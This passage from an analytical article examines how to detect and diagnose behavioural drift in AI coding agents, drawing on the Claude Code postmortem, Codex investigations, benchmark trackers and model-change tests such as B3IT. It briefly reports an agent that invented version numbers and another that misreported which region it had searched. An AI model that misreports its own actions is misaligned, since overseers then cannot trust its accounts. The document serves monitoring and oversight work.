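Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, replied to the complaint on April 6. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the interface and did not affect how much the model reasoned. Logs saved under that setting contain no readable reasoning, and he suggested that Claude may have inferred from its absence that the model had reasoned less.

This answers one of the analysis's main arguments, that the complaints began just as the reasoning disappeared. It doesn't explain the fall of about two thirds, estimated from the signatures, that came before any reasoning was hidden. Cherny named two other changes to account for that fall. On February 9, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code began to use "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how long to reason at each step. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), Anthropic lowered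 the default effort setting to medium. Anthropic had evaluated both changes, and users could reverse either one.

However, in the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, a user who identified himself as Vanik, the analysis's author, wrote that the decline had occurred with both changes already reversed: effort was at maximum and adaptive thinking was off. He didn't say when he had chosen those settings. Neither change explains his logs if the settings applied from early February, but both remain possible causes of the earlier fall if he chose them in March, after noticing a problem.

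Anthropic can see the settings that a user's software sends, and Cherny later checked them for five transcripts from another user. The effort setting had been high on every request, so the lower default had not caused the errors. The model had not reasoned at all in the turns where the agent invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while its answers were correct in the turns with long reasoning. Cherny tentatively suggested that adaptive thinking allotted too little reasoning to some turns, and he advised switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon reported similarly poor results with it off.

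Five transcripts are too few to establish the cause, especially since users had picked them because something went wrong. They still show why it helps to have the trace and the settings together. Cherny could not have told from the final answers alone whether the model had reasoned briefly or not at all.

### The three causes in the April postmortem

On April 23, Anthropic published the results of a longer investigation, which traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

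| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 |

The first was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Claude Code notified users that medium was the new default, and most kept it, but so many complained that Anthropic restored high effort. Anthropic made opposite decisions from the same evidence because it weighed speed and quality differently each time.

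The second was a programming error. Anthropic wanted to save users money by deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted it once, but did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

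This fault got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how reasoning appeared on screen suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The fault also made the servers reprocess text that they would normally have cached, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Comparing token records from sessions with and without a long pause might have revealed the fault earlier than any test of the finished code.

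The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

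A loss this small is hard to detect. If the 3% loss means a fall in the success rate from 60% to 57%, the formula used earlier shows that detecting it with 90% power takes about 4,600 runs per version. Testing both prompts on the same tasks would reduce that number. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs it used or the scores on its other evaluations, so readers can't tell how reliable the 3% figure is or whether the line did harm elsewhere.

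The company also acknowledges that neither its evaluations nor its internal use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. An average over all users would also have mixed affected and unaffected sessions. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

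### What happened in February

Cherny's reply and the postmortem together provide dates to set against the weekly figures from Vanik's logs.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 (from January 30) | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking, February 9 |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort, March 4; reasoning gradually hidden from March 5 |
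| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Fault that deleted reasoning, March 26 |
| March 30 (to April 1) | 1.6 | |

The ratio halved from 6.3 to 3.2 before the first of the three changes in the postmortem, then halved again to 1.6 by the end of the logs. Lower effort could have contributed to the second fall but not to the first. The March 26 fault overlaps with only the last week of the logs, and the prompt instruction came two weeks after the logs ended.

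Effort also seems to have too weak an effect to explain the second fall. In Badertdinov and Golubev's controlled runs of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, agents made 3.3 reads and searches per file change at the highest effort setting in the comparison, 2.9 at medium and 2.7 at low. Going from the highest setting to medium lowered the ratio by only about a tenth, because the agents made fewer changes as well as fewer reads. Opus 4.6 on a large private codebase might react more strongly, but the effect would have to be several times larger to account for a halving.

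The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes at the end would have been a better indicator of lower effort, since it was only 24% even at medium, compared with 67% at the highest setting. Vanik's analysis doesn't include this share, although it should be possible to calculate from the logs.

The ratio first fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week after Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking arrived, so they are the obvious candidates for the cause. The postmortem doesn't discuss adaptive thinking as a cause. A new model can work differently from the one it replaces even if neither has changed since its release. Opus 4.6 could therefore have contributed to the fall even if "the models themselves didn't regress", as an Anthropic account quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* stated.

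The "good" period runs from January 30 to February 12, which includes days before and after the launch. Its first sessions presumably used an older model, even though Claude, writing as Opus 4.6, describes the falling ratio as its own. The logs record which model each session used, so it would be easy to analyse the two models separately. If the ratio fell sharply at the switch within each project, that would support the new model or adaptive thinking as the cause, but it wouldn't show which of the two was responsible.

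Another user's logs provide a rough check on the model change. Christie (2026), in *Claude Code EAP Report*, compared Opus 4.5 and 4.6 across 2,837 of his own Claude Code tasks. The newer model made 44% more tool calls per task and wrote 2.5 times as much output. This is evidence against the newer model generally doing less, although a higher total could still include fewer reads per edit. Of Christie's 529 comparisons, only 21 remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. Because the tasks were all his own, the results also can't show how Opus 4.6 behaved on Vanik's.

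The other main explanation is that Vanik's work changed. The ratio had already fallen from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, before any of the dated changes. The first figure covers three days and may reflect a single bout of research. This drop shows how far the ratio could move for reasons unrelated to the later complaints, and without the January logs there is no way to tell what a normal month looked like.

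One commenter in the Hacker News discussion wondered whether the codebase had become too tangled for any agent to maintain after Vanik's agents added 191,000 lines over a weekend in February. That could explain a decline in quality without a change in the agent, but it is less clear why a larger, messier codebase would lead an agent to read less of it.

An undisclosed change at Anthropic is also possible, but there is no direct evidence for one. It seems most likely that the new model, adaptive thinking and the growth in Vanik's work all lowered the ratio in February, and that lower effort reduced it further in March if his settings allowed it. The logs don't show how much each contributed, because the changes came close together and the tasks were never repeated.

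### Two earlier investigations

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier series of complaints that the harness did not cause. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. A routine change on August 29 made the error much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Two other faults corrupted the choice of tokens, so some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions.

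An average success rate could easily hide the first of these faults. Even if every misrouted request had made its task fail, an error rate of 0.8% would have lowered a 60% success rate by only about half a percentage point. Some users were affected much more, because once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to keep doing so. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted.

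Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Recovery keeps the success rate up but usually takes extra steps, such as a second edit or another test, so comparing traces might have detected the problem. Anthropic couldn't freely examine its users' traces because its privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations that users haven't reported. Users such as Vanik don't face this restriction with their own logs.

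OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. More sessions had grown so long that the agent had to replace the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A bug in how tokens were chosen, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the agent switch languages mid-sentence.

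The team added a feedback command that linked each complaint to the exact hardware that ran the conversation. It tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards and used statistical models to relate users' hourly return rates to the version, hardware, time of day and other factors. It also found that users were connecting more outside tools, so some of the change in Codex's behaviour may have come from how people used it.

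Even this investigation missed a fault. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, written by the developer who traced it, version 0.43 began removing certain settings from the environment in which the agent ran other programs. On some computers, those programs could no longer find their fast mathematical libraries and used slow ones without warning. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. The version came out on October 1, 2025, but OpenAI didn't fix the fault until January 2026, after the developer showed how to reproduce it.

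OpenAI had tested the faulty version, but the tests would have shown the problem only on a computer with the affected libraries. Codex's logs record how long each tool call takes, so a user with such a computer who compared the same calculation before and after the update would have seen it take eleven times as long, even if the agent still reached the right result.

### Daily benchmark trackers

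Independent trackers avoid the main weakness of Vanik's logs, because they give the agent the same kind of task every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes Marginlab's tracker, which runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro each day and reports the share it solves. To count as a significant change, the success rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points when measured on one day's results, 4.8 points on a week's results and 2.3 points on four weeks' results.

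These thresholds are too high to detect short, mild problems. The prompt instruction of April 16 was in use for four days, long enough for the tracker to run about 200 tasks. If the instruction lowered the tracker's success rate by 3 points, from about 55%, the chance of seeing a statistically significant fall was only about 13%. The tracker would have needed nearly two months of daily runs to reach 90% power.

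Some faults end even sooner. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that two faults degraded Codex for about 48 hours in May 2026 before OpenAI announced a fix. A tracker running 50 tasks a day would have collected about 100 results in that time, which is only enough to detect a drop of roughly 10 points or more.

A tracker is much more informative about changes that last a month. On April 6, when the effort default had been at medium for almost five weeks, a commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that Marginlab's tracker showed no problem. If the tracker used the default setting, a loss of more than about 4 points would probably have shown up by then. The tracker's result fits Anthropic's finding that medium effort did only slightly worse on most tasks. Vanik's agents worked unattended for half an hour or more under thousands of words of project rules. An agent could get worse at that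 kind of work and still solve the benchmark's tasks, so the result doesn't contradict Vanik.

Trackers also produce some false alarms. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's success rate with a 90% confidence interval. Even if an agent never changed, about nine or ten of its 95 intervals would miss the true rate. Someone who picked out the worst days and then looked for an update near them would probably find one.

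Comparing results from different sets of tasks can also mislead. In April 2026, some users took published benchmark scores as confirmation that Opus 4.6 had declined. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different test sets and that the differences were small on the tasks the sets shared, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

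Besides outcomes, Marginlab displays the number of tokens, the running time and the number of tool calls, so a reader can see whether Claude Code has begun to take more steps to solve the same number of tasks. Adding reads per edit would give Vanik's measurement on a stable mix of tasks. Because the ratio draws on many tool calls in each run, it might reveal a change in the agent's behaviour well before the success rate moved.

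## Keeping a baseline in use and finding the cause of a shift

Vanik could not tell a change in Claude Code from a change in his own work, because he had few logs from before the decline and never repeated a task. An operator can avoid both problems by gathering a baseline early and keeping the means to rerun the agent. Most published advice on how to do this comes from software vendors, and surveys give some idea of how many organisations do something similar. These sources rarely include tests of whether the practices work.

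### How many organisations monitor for drift

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) reports that 48% of organisations monitor their AI systems in production. The survey ran online from February to May 2025 and had 351 respondents, recruited mainly through newsletters, industry partners and advertising. The 48% figure combines monitoring for accuracy, drift and misuse, so the share that looks for drift may be lower. Only 30% of organisations had generative AI in production, so some respondents may have been thinking of older kinds of AI. The report gives the share of small companies that monitor as 9% in one place and 29% in another.

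Surveys of people who build agents suggest that recording traces is more common than testing. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, reported in its *State of Agent Engineering* that 71.5% of respondents with agents in production had full tracing. Among all respondents, 52.4% ran evaluations on test sets and 37.3% evaluated live runs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests. These figures don't show how many organisations compare an agent's traces with earlier ones.

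### Fixed test inputs or live traffic

An engineer can collect new traces by running the agent on a fixed set of test inputs or by recording its everyday work. Red Hat, a software company, recommends fixed inputs in a guide from July 2026. Each of its "golden queries" is a stored request with a list of the tools the agent should call. For instance, a question about two price plans should lead to a price lookup, while "Hello" should lead to no tool call. The test runs each query eight times every night and passes if the agent picks the right tools in a set share of runs, such as 85%.

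Eight runs per query give a noisy result. If at least seven must be right, an agent that picks the right tools 90% of the time will fail the query on about 19% of nights, although nothing is wrong. Red Hat considers a threshold too strict if it causes false failures more than about 5% of the time. Accepting six of eight would lower this agent's rate to 4%, but if its accuracy dropped to 75%, the query would still pass on 68% of nights. Pooling results over several nights or similar queries would work better than reacting to one failure.

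Fixed inputs keep the mix of tasks constant, but the agent under test may differ from the deployed one. It may lack the deployed agent's accumulated memories or have different settings. The AWS guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives the example of a safety setting that someone changes during an incident. If nobody changes it back, the agent can pass every test and still behave differently in production.

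Live traffic covers real inputs without requiring extra runs. Bhardwaj points out that the operator discovers a problem only after it has affected users, so he recommends release tests as well. The mix of inputs can also change. The lender can correct for this by calculating separate skip rates for applications with and without a payroll record, then weighting each rate by that group's share in the baseline. In the earlier example, the overall rate rose from 10% to 30% because more applicants had payroll records. With the baseline weights, the rate is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 0%, or 10%, in both periods. The correction works only for recorded differences between applications.

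A baseline can also replace the list of expected tools. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, which sends generated test requests to an agent and records which tools the agent uses for requests within its stated purpose. If a weather agent normally looks up the weather but answers a question about Tokyo from general knowledge, AgentTrust flags the missing tool call. It leaves failed tool calls out of the score, so a broken weather service doesn't count against the agent. Red Hat acknowledges that the method is harder to use on agents with dozens of tools, because the test requests may never trigger the rarely used ones.

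In *Agentic drift*, an IBM Consulting article, Mirza instead recommends listing the required steps. In his hypothetical case, a network-planning agent stops checking, after a model update, whether two cable routes are fully separate, and a comparison with the list shows the omission. The lender could use a list for the income check and a baseline for unexpected changes.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

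AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends building a baseline from two to four weeks of measurements, such as tool choices and how often the agent passes a case to a human. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look abnormal, as the agent's normal work changes. It therefore advises continually replacing old data with new, using weekly windows for an agent under active development and windows of a month or more for a stable one.

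*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for data that change over time, describes four main kinds of baseline. A fixed window keeps the same data until someone resets it. A growing window keeps the old data and adds the new, and a sliding window drops the oldest data as new data arrive. The fourth kind keeps a model trained on the earlier data instead of the data themselves. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) notes that a sliding baseline compares the present only with the recent past, so it can miss a slow change.

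Suppose the lender handles 200 applications a week and the skip rate rises by one percentage point a week, from 2% to 25% over 23 weeks. If an engineer compares each week with the one before, the chance of a significant result is only about 8% to 16% each time, compared with 5% for an unchanged agent. If the engineer instead uses the first week as a fixed baseline, there is roughly a 90% chance of detecting the change by the seventh week after it, when the skip rate is 9%. A growing baseline has an average skip rate of about 13% at the end, far enough below 25% to show a difference, but an alarm would probably come later than with the fixed baseline.

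This problem may affect the tool that AWS suggests. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Anomaly Detection*, the software learns the expected range of a measurement from up to two weeks of data. The loan agent's skip rate would rise by only two points in that time, so the expected range would probably rise with it. AWS lets users exclude periods such as deployments from the data, which keeps brief disturbances out of the baseline but not a slow rise.

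Running both a sliding and a fixed baseline seems better than choosing one. The sliding baseline can reveal a sudden change without raising alarms about last year's approved updates. The fixed one can reveal slow drift, and the engineer can check each difference it shows against the list of approved changes.

### What to record with each trace

To find the cause of a shift, an engineer needs to know what was running at the time. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system that stores the system prompt, the tool definitions, the full text sent to the model before each call, and every memory the harness selected or modified. For each run, it also records both the model name the operator requested and the one the provider reported.

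Checking the model name and prompt stored with each record can show which records to exclude from a study. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) excluded 2,000 records because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the model in the protocol, and another 66 because the stored prompt belonged to a different question. Nobody could have found these records afterwards without the stored model name and prompt.

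The record should contain the settings that the software sent, which may differ from those in a configuration file. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found that his logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although the requests had left the temperature out, so those agents had run at the provider's default. His software also filled in a standard decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer, and logged it in the same way as a real decision, so a rise in unreadable answers would have looked like a change in the agent's judgement.

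An agent can misreport its own tool calls, so its account can't safely replace a log. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, mention an agent at Oracle that reported searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. They propose recording tool calls with separate software that the agent can't alter, and storing the versions of the agent, model and prompt with each run.

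For the loan agent, each trace would need to include the requested and reported model names, the prompt version, the tool definitions, the sampling and effort settings, the retry rules and the memories the agent retrieved. It would also need to include the tax office's replies and error messages. These records contain personal data, so the lender would have to remove or protect names and tax numbers while still being able to match a tax number in a call to the one in the application.

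### After an approved change

When the lender approves a new model, it expects some behaviour to change, so the old baseline will trigger unnecessary alarms. Leshin and colleagues' monitor of model services automatically makes the newest measurement the baseline after each detected change. That works for finding when a provider's service changed, but it would make a 25% skip rate the loan agent's new baseline after a single alarm.

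A safer order is to compare the two versions before release, have someone judge the differences, and only then build the new baseline from the approved version. The comparison needs repeated runs of each input. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of switching between model versions, cites earlier tests in which running each item once missed 42% of the items that reliably changed. In all nine of its own comparisons, some items reliably improved while others reliably got worse. An average over all loan applications could therefore stay the same while the agent becomes less careful with self-employed applicants.

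The old baseline is still worth keeping. If each of five updates raises the skip rate by two percentage points, the rate goes from 2% to 12%, even though each version behaves much like the one before it. Comparing every release with the original baseline as well, or with a fixed limit from the credit policy, would reveal the gradual increase.

Traces from the old version may also become impossible to replace. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that providers have been withdrawing commercial models roughly every 12 months. An operator who wants to compare a later agent with the current one has to run the current agent several times on each test input before the provider withdraws its model.

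### What an alert should trigger

AWS recommends sending problems with speed or errors to an automated investigation, sending changes in behaviour to a human reviewer, and immediately escalating anything relevant to security, so that staff don't start ignoring alerts. It also advises operators to compare test and production configurations regularly and raise an alert about any difference that no approved change explains.

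Sorting alerts by type can give them the wrong urgency. A missing income check is a change in behaviour, so it would wait for a reviewer while the agent might keep recommending loans to people whose income nobody had verified. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists four responses to drift: blocking the action, rolling back the change, letting the agent continue with reduced functions, or escalating to a human. The lender could immediately block any recommendation without an income check, whatever the cause, and leave a change in the order of harmless lookups for the reviewer.

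Rolling back every change at once may stop the skips quickly, but the lender won't know which change to avoid next time.

### A new model, a new prompt, or both

Suppose the lender installs a new model and a new prompt on the same day, and the skip rate rises from 2% to 25%. The engineer reruns the old configuration next to the new one, on the same applications and during the same days, with the same starting memory for each run. If the old configuration now skips the check just as often, the cause lies outside both changes, perhaps in the tax office's service or in a silent update to the old model. If it still skips only 2%, the engineer can test the two changes separately. With both old and both new versions, there are four combinations:

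| Cause of the skips | Old model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | New model, old prompt | New model, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 2% | 25% | 2% | 25% |
| New model | 2% | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the combination | 2% | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Something outside both | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The third row could arise if the new prompt told the agent to avoid unnecessary lookups. The old model might have verified income anyway, while the new one follows the instruction literally and skips the check when the application already states an income. The old prompt gives the new model no such instruction.

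In this case, changing one component at a time can mislead. If the engineer starts from the old agent and adds either change alone, no skips occur, so both changes seem harmless. If the engineer starts from the new agent and restores only the old prompt, the skips stop and the new prompt seems to be at fault. Restoring only the old model would make the new model seem to be at fault. The engineer has to test all four combinations of prompt and model to see that the skips occur only when both changes are present. The lender can then choose the easier remedy, which is probably to rewrite one sentence of the prompt.

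Statisticians call such a joint effect an interaction. Its size is the skip rate with both changes, minus the rates with each change alone, plus the rate with neither:

25% − 2% − 2% + 2% = 23 percentage points

By the same approximation as before, detecting this interaction with 90% power takes about 40 applications per combination, or 160 runs in total. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about four times as many runs if the variation stayed the same.

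Interactions also occur in real agents. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, tried two additions to the harness separately and together. With the more capable models, either addition alone raised the success rate from near zero to about 55–60%, and using both raised it little further. For a Sonnet model in Claude Code, the rate of unsafe actions with both additions was 21.9 percentage points lower than the sum of their separate effects would suggest, because one addition reduced the unsafe actions that the other had caused.

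Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much the pairing of model and harness matters across 22 benchmarks. They scored how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, where 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models inside them, because a model that does well in one harness may do poorly in another. Even unlimited extra tasks would have raised the scores for models by at most about 0.10. These results concern success rates rather than steps, but they suggest that the lender should test a new model in its own harness instead of relying on tests in someone else's.

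Each component may contain several changes. A new prompt might have ten edited sentences, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* could not separate the effect of a harness's structure from the effect of the prompts inside it. Once the lender knows that the prompt matters, it can narrow down the cause by restoring the old sentences in groups, as long as it checks for sentences that have an effect only together.

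### Replaying recorded tool results

Rerunning both configurations on live services leaves one source of variation, because the tax office may answer the two agents differently. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the software supplies stored results. Vispute and Kadam propose using controlled replays to compare a new model or prompt with an old one on past cases without access to live systems, though their evidence so far is preliminary.

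The engineer can test whether an outside service caused the change by running a replay in which the current agent receives the tax office's stored replies from March. If the agent completes the check with those replies but not with today's, the likely cause is a change in the replies, such as a renamed field. If it skips the check with both, the engineer can look for the cause in the model or harness.

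However, a changed agent may make a call that is not in the record. The loan agent might request income for 2025 when the stored reply is for 2024. As Khatchadourian notes, a fixed list of replies then isn't enough, and the engineer needs a rule for unmatched calls. Returning the nearest stored reply could give the agent false information. Leaving out runs with unmatched calls would remove the runs in which the agent changed most, so it is better to count them as a separate result.

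Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, present a tool that replays part of a run from the record and executes the rest live. In one of their cases, a refund agent had used the order number as the amount to refund. Their test replays that request from the record and runs the repaired refund tool live, to check that it now refuses. The replay stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the record, but it doesn't detect the same steps occurring in a different order. In all six cases, the tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. This shows that the mechanism works as intended, but it doesn't show how many real faults the tests would catch, because Chawla and Koul simulated the model's replies and wrote the cases and tests together.

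One replay per configuration is rarely enough, because an unchanged agent can take different steps even when it reaches the same result. In Khatchadourian's tests on data problems, which ran each case three times, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For a record with a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record every time but called the tool for alerting a human in only one run. An engineer comparing one run from before an update with one from after it might have blamed the update for that difference.

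### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

The comparison of old and new configurations assumes that the old model is still the same. An operator who rents a model can't inspect it, but can test whether its replies have changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a cheap test of this kind, which they call B3IT. The hypothesis of no change is

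θ₀ = θ₁

where θ₀ stands for the model's internal parameters when monitoring began and θ₁ for those at the time of the check.

The test relies on what Chauvin and colleagues call "border inputs", for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At temperature 0, the model normally gives the same first token every time. With a tie, tiny differences in computation can change which token the model picks, so more than one appears over repeated requests. Even a very small change to the model can break the tie, so that only one appears.

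The software sends many very short inputs three times each and keeps those that produced more than one first token. It then sends each of these 50 times to establish a baseline. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears only in the baseline replies or only in the later replies counts as evidence of a change.

With few requests, this rule would raise many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely and the software makes three new requests, all three replies start with the same token a quarter of the time. In practice, the method therefore uses five border inputs, with three requests each, and averages the distance

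TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of each token. If an input goes from an even split to a single token, its distance is 0.5. For an unchanged model, all five inputs would show this by chance in only about 0.1% of checks, assuming even splits and independent replies.

B3IT scored 0.90 at detecting slight changes that the researchers had made to nine small open models, where 1 means perfect separation of changed from unchanged models and 0.5 means guessing. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next best method that used only the replies scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the only change to a model was a single step of extra training, B3IT scored 0.87.

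The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 low-cost commercial services. The search left out expensive models, and it failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of the output was not visible. In an earlier trial, the researchers monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. The provider's public notes confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different 14-billion-parameter one. The other seven were not directly confirmed, so the trial doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

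B3IT needs 15 requests per check, compared with 800 for Leshin and colleagues' monitor, but it may need new border inputs after each change. A provider that wants to hide a substitution could probably evade either method. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research that found that testing outputs alone does not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

### A changed model and a changed agent

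A positive test means the replies to certain short prompts have changed, but this may not affect the agent's behaviour. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The small disturbance from such a switch can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, but it would hardly affect the loan agent's choice if the agent had a 98% probability of choosing the income check.

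A new prompt, a renamed field or accumulated memory can also change the agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. The test can miss a model change that affects long tasks but not responses to the chosen prompts. The lender would therefore use the test to narrow the search for a cause. If the skip rate rose in the same week as a detected model change, that change is a plausible cause. If the test detected no change, the engineer would check the prompt, tools and memory first.

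To confirm that suspicion, the engineer would have to run the old model again, which is impossible if the provider has replaced it under the same name. They would then have only the stored traces and couldn't fill in the "old model" columns of the table. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid this by keeping a copy of the weights and the software that served them.
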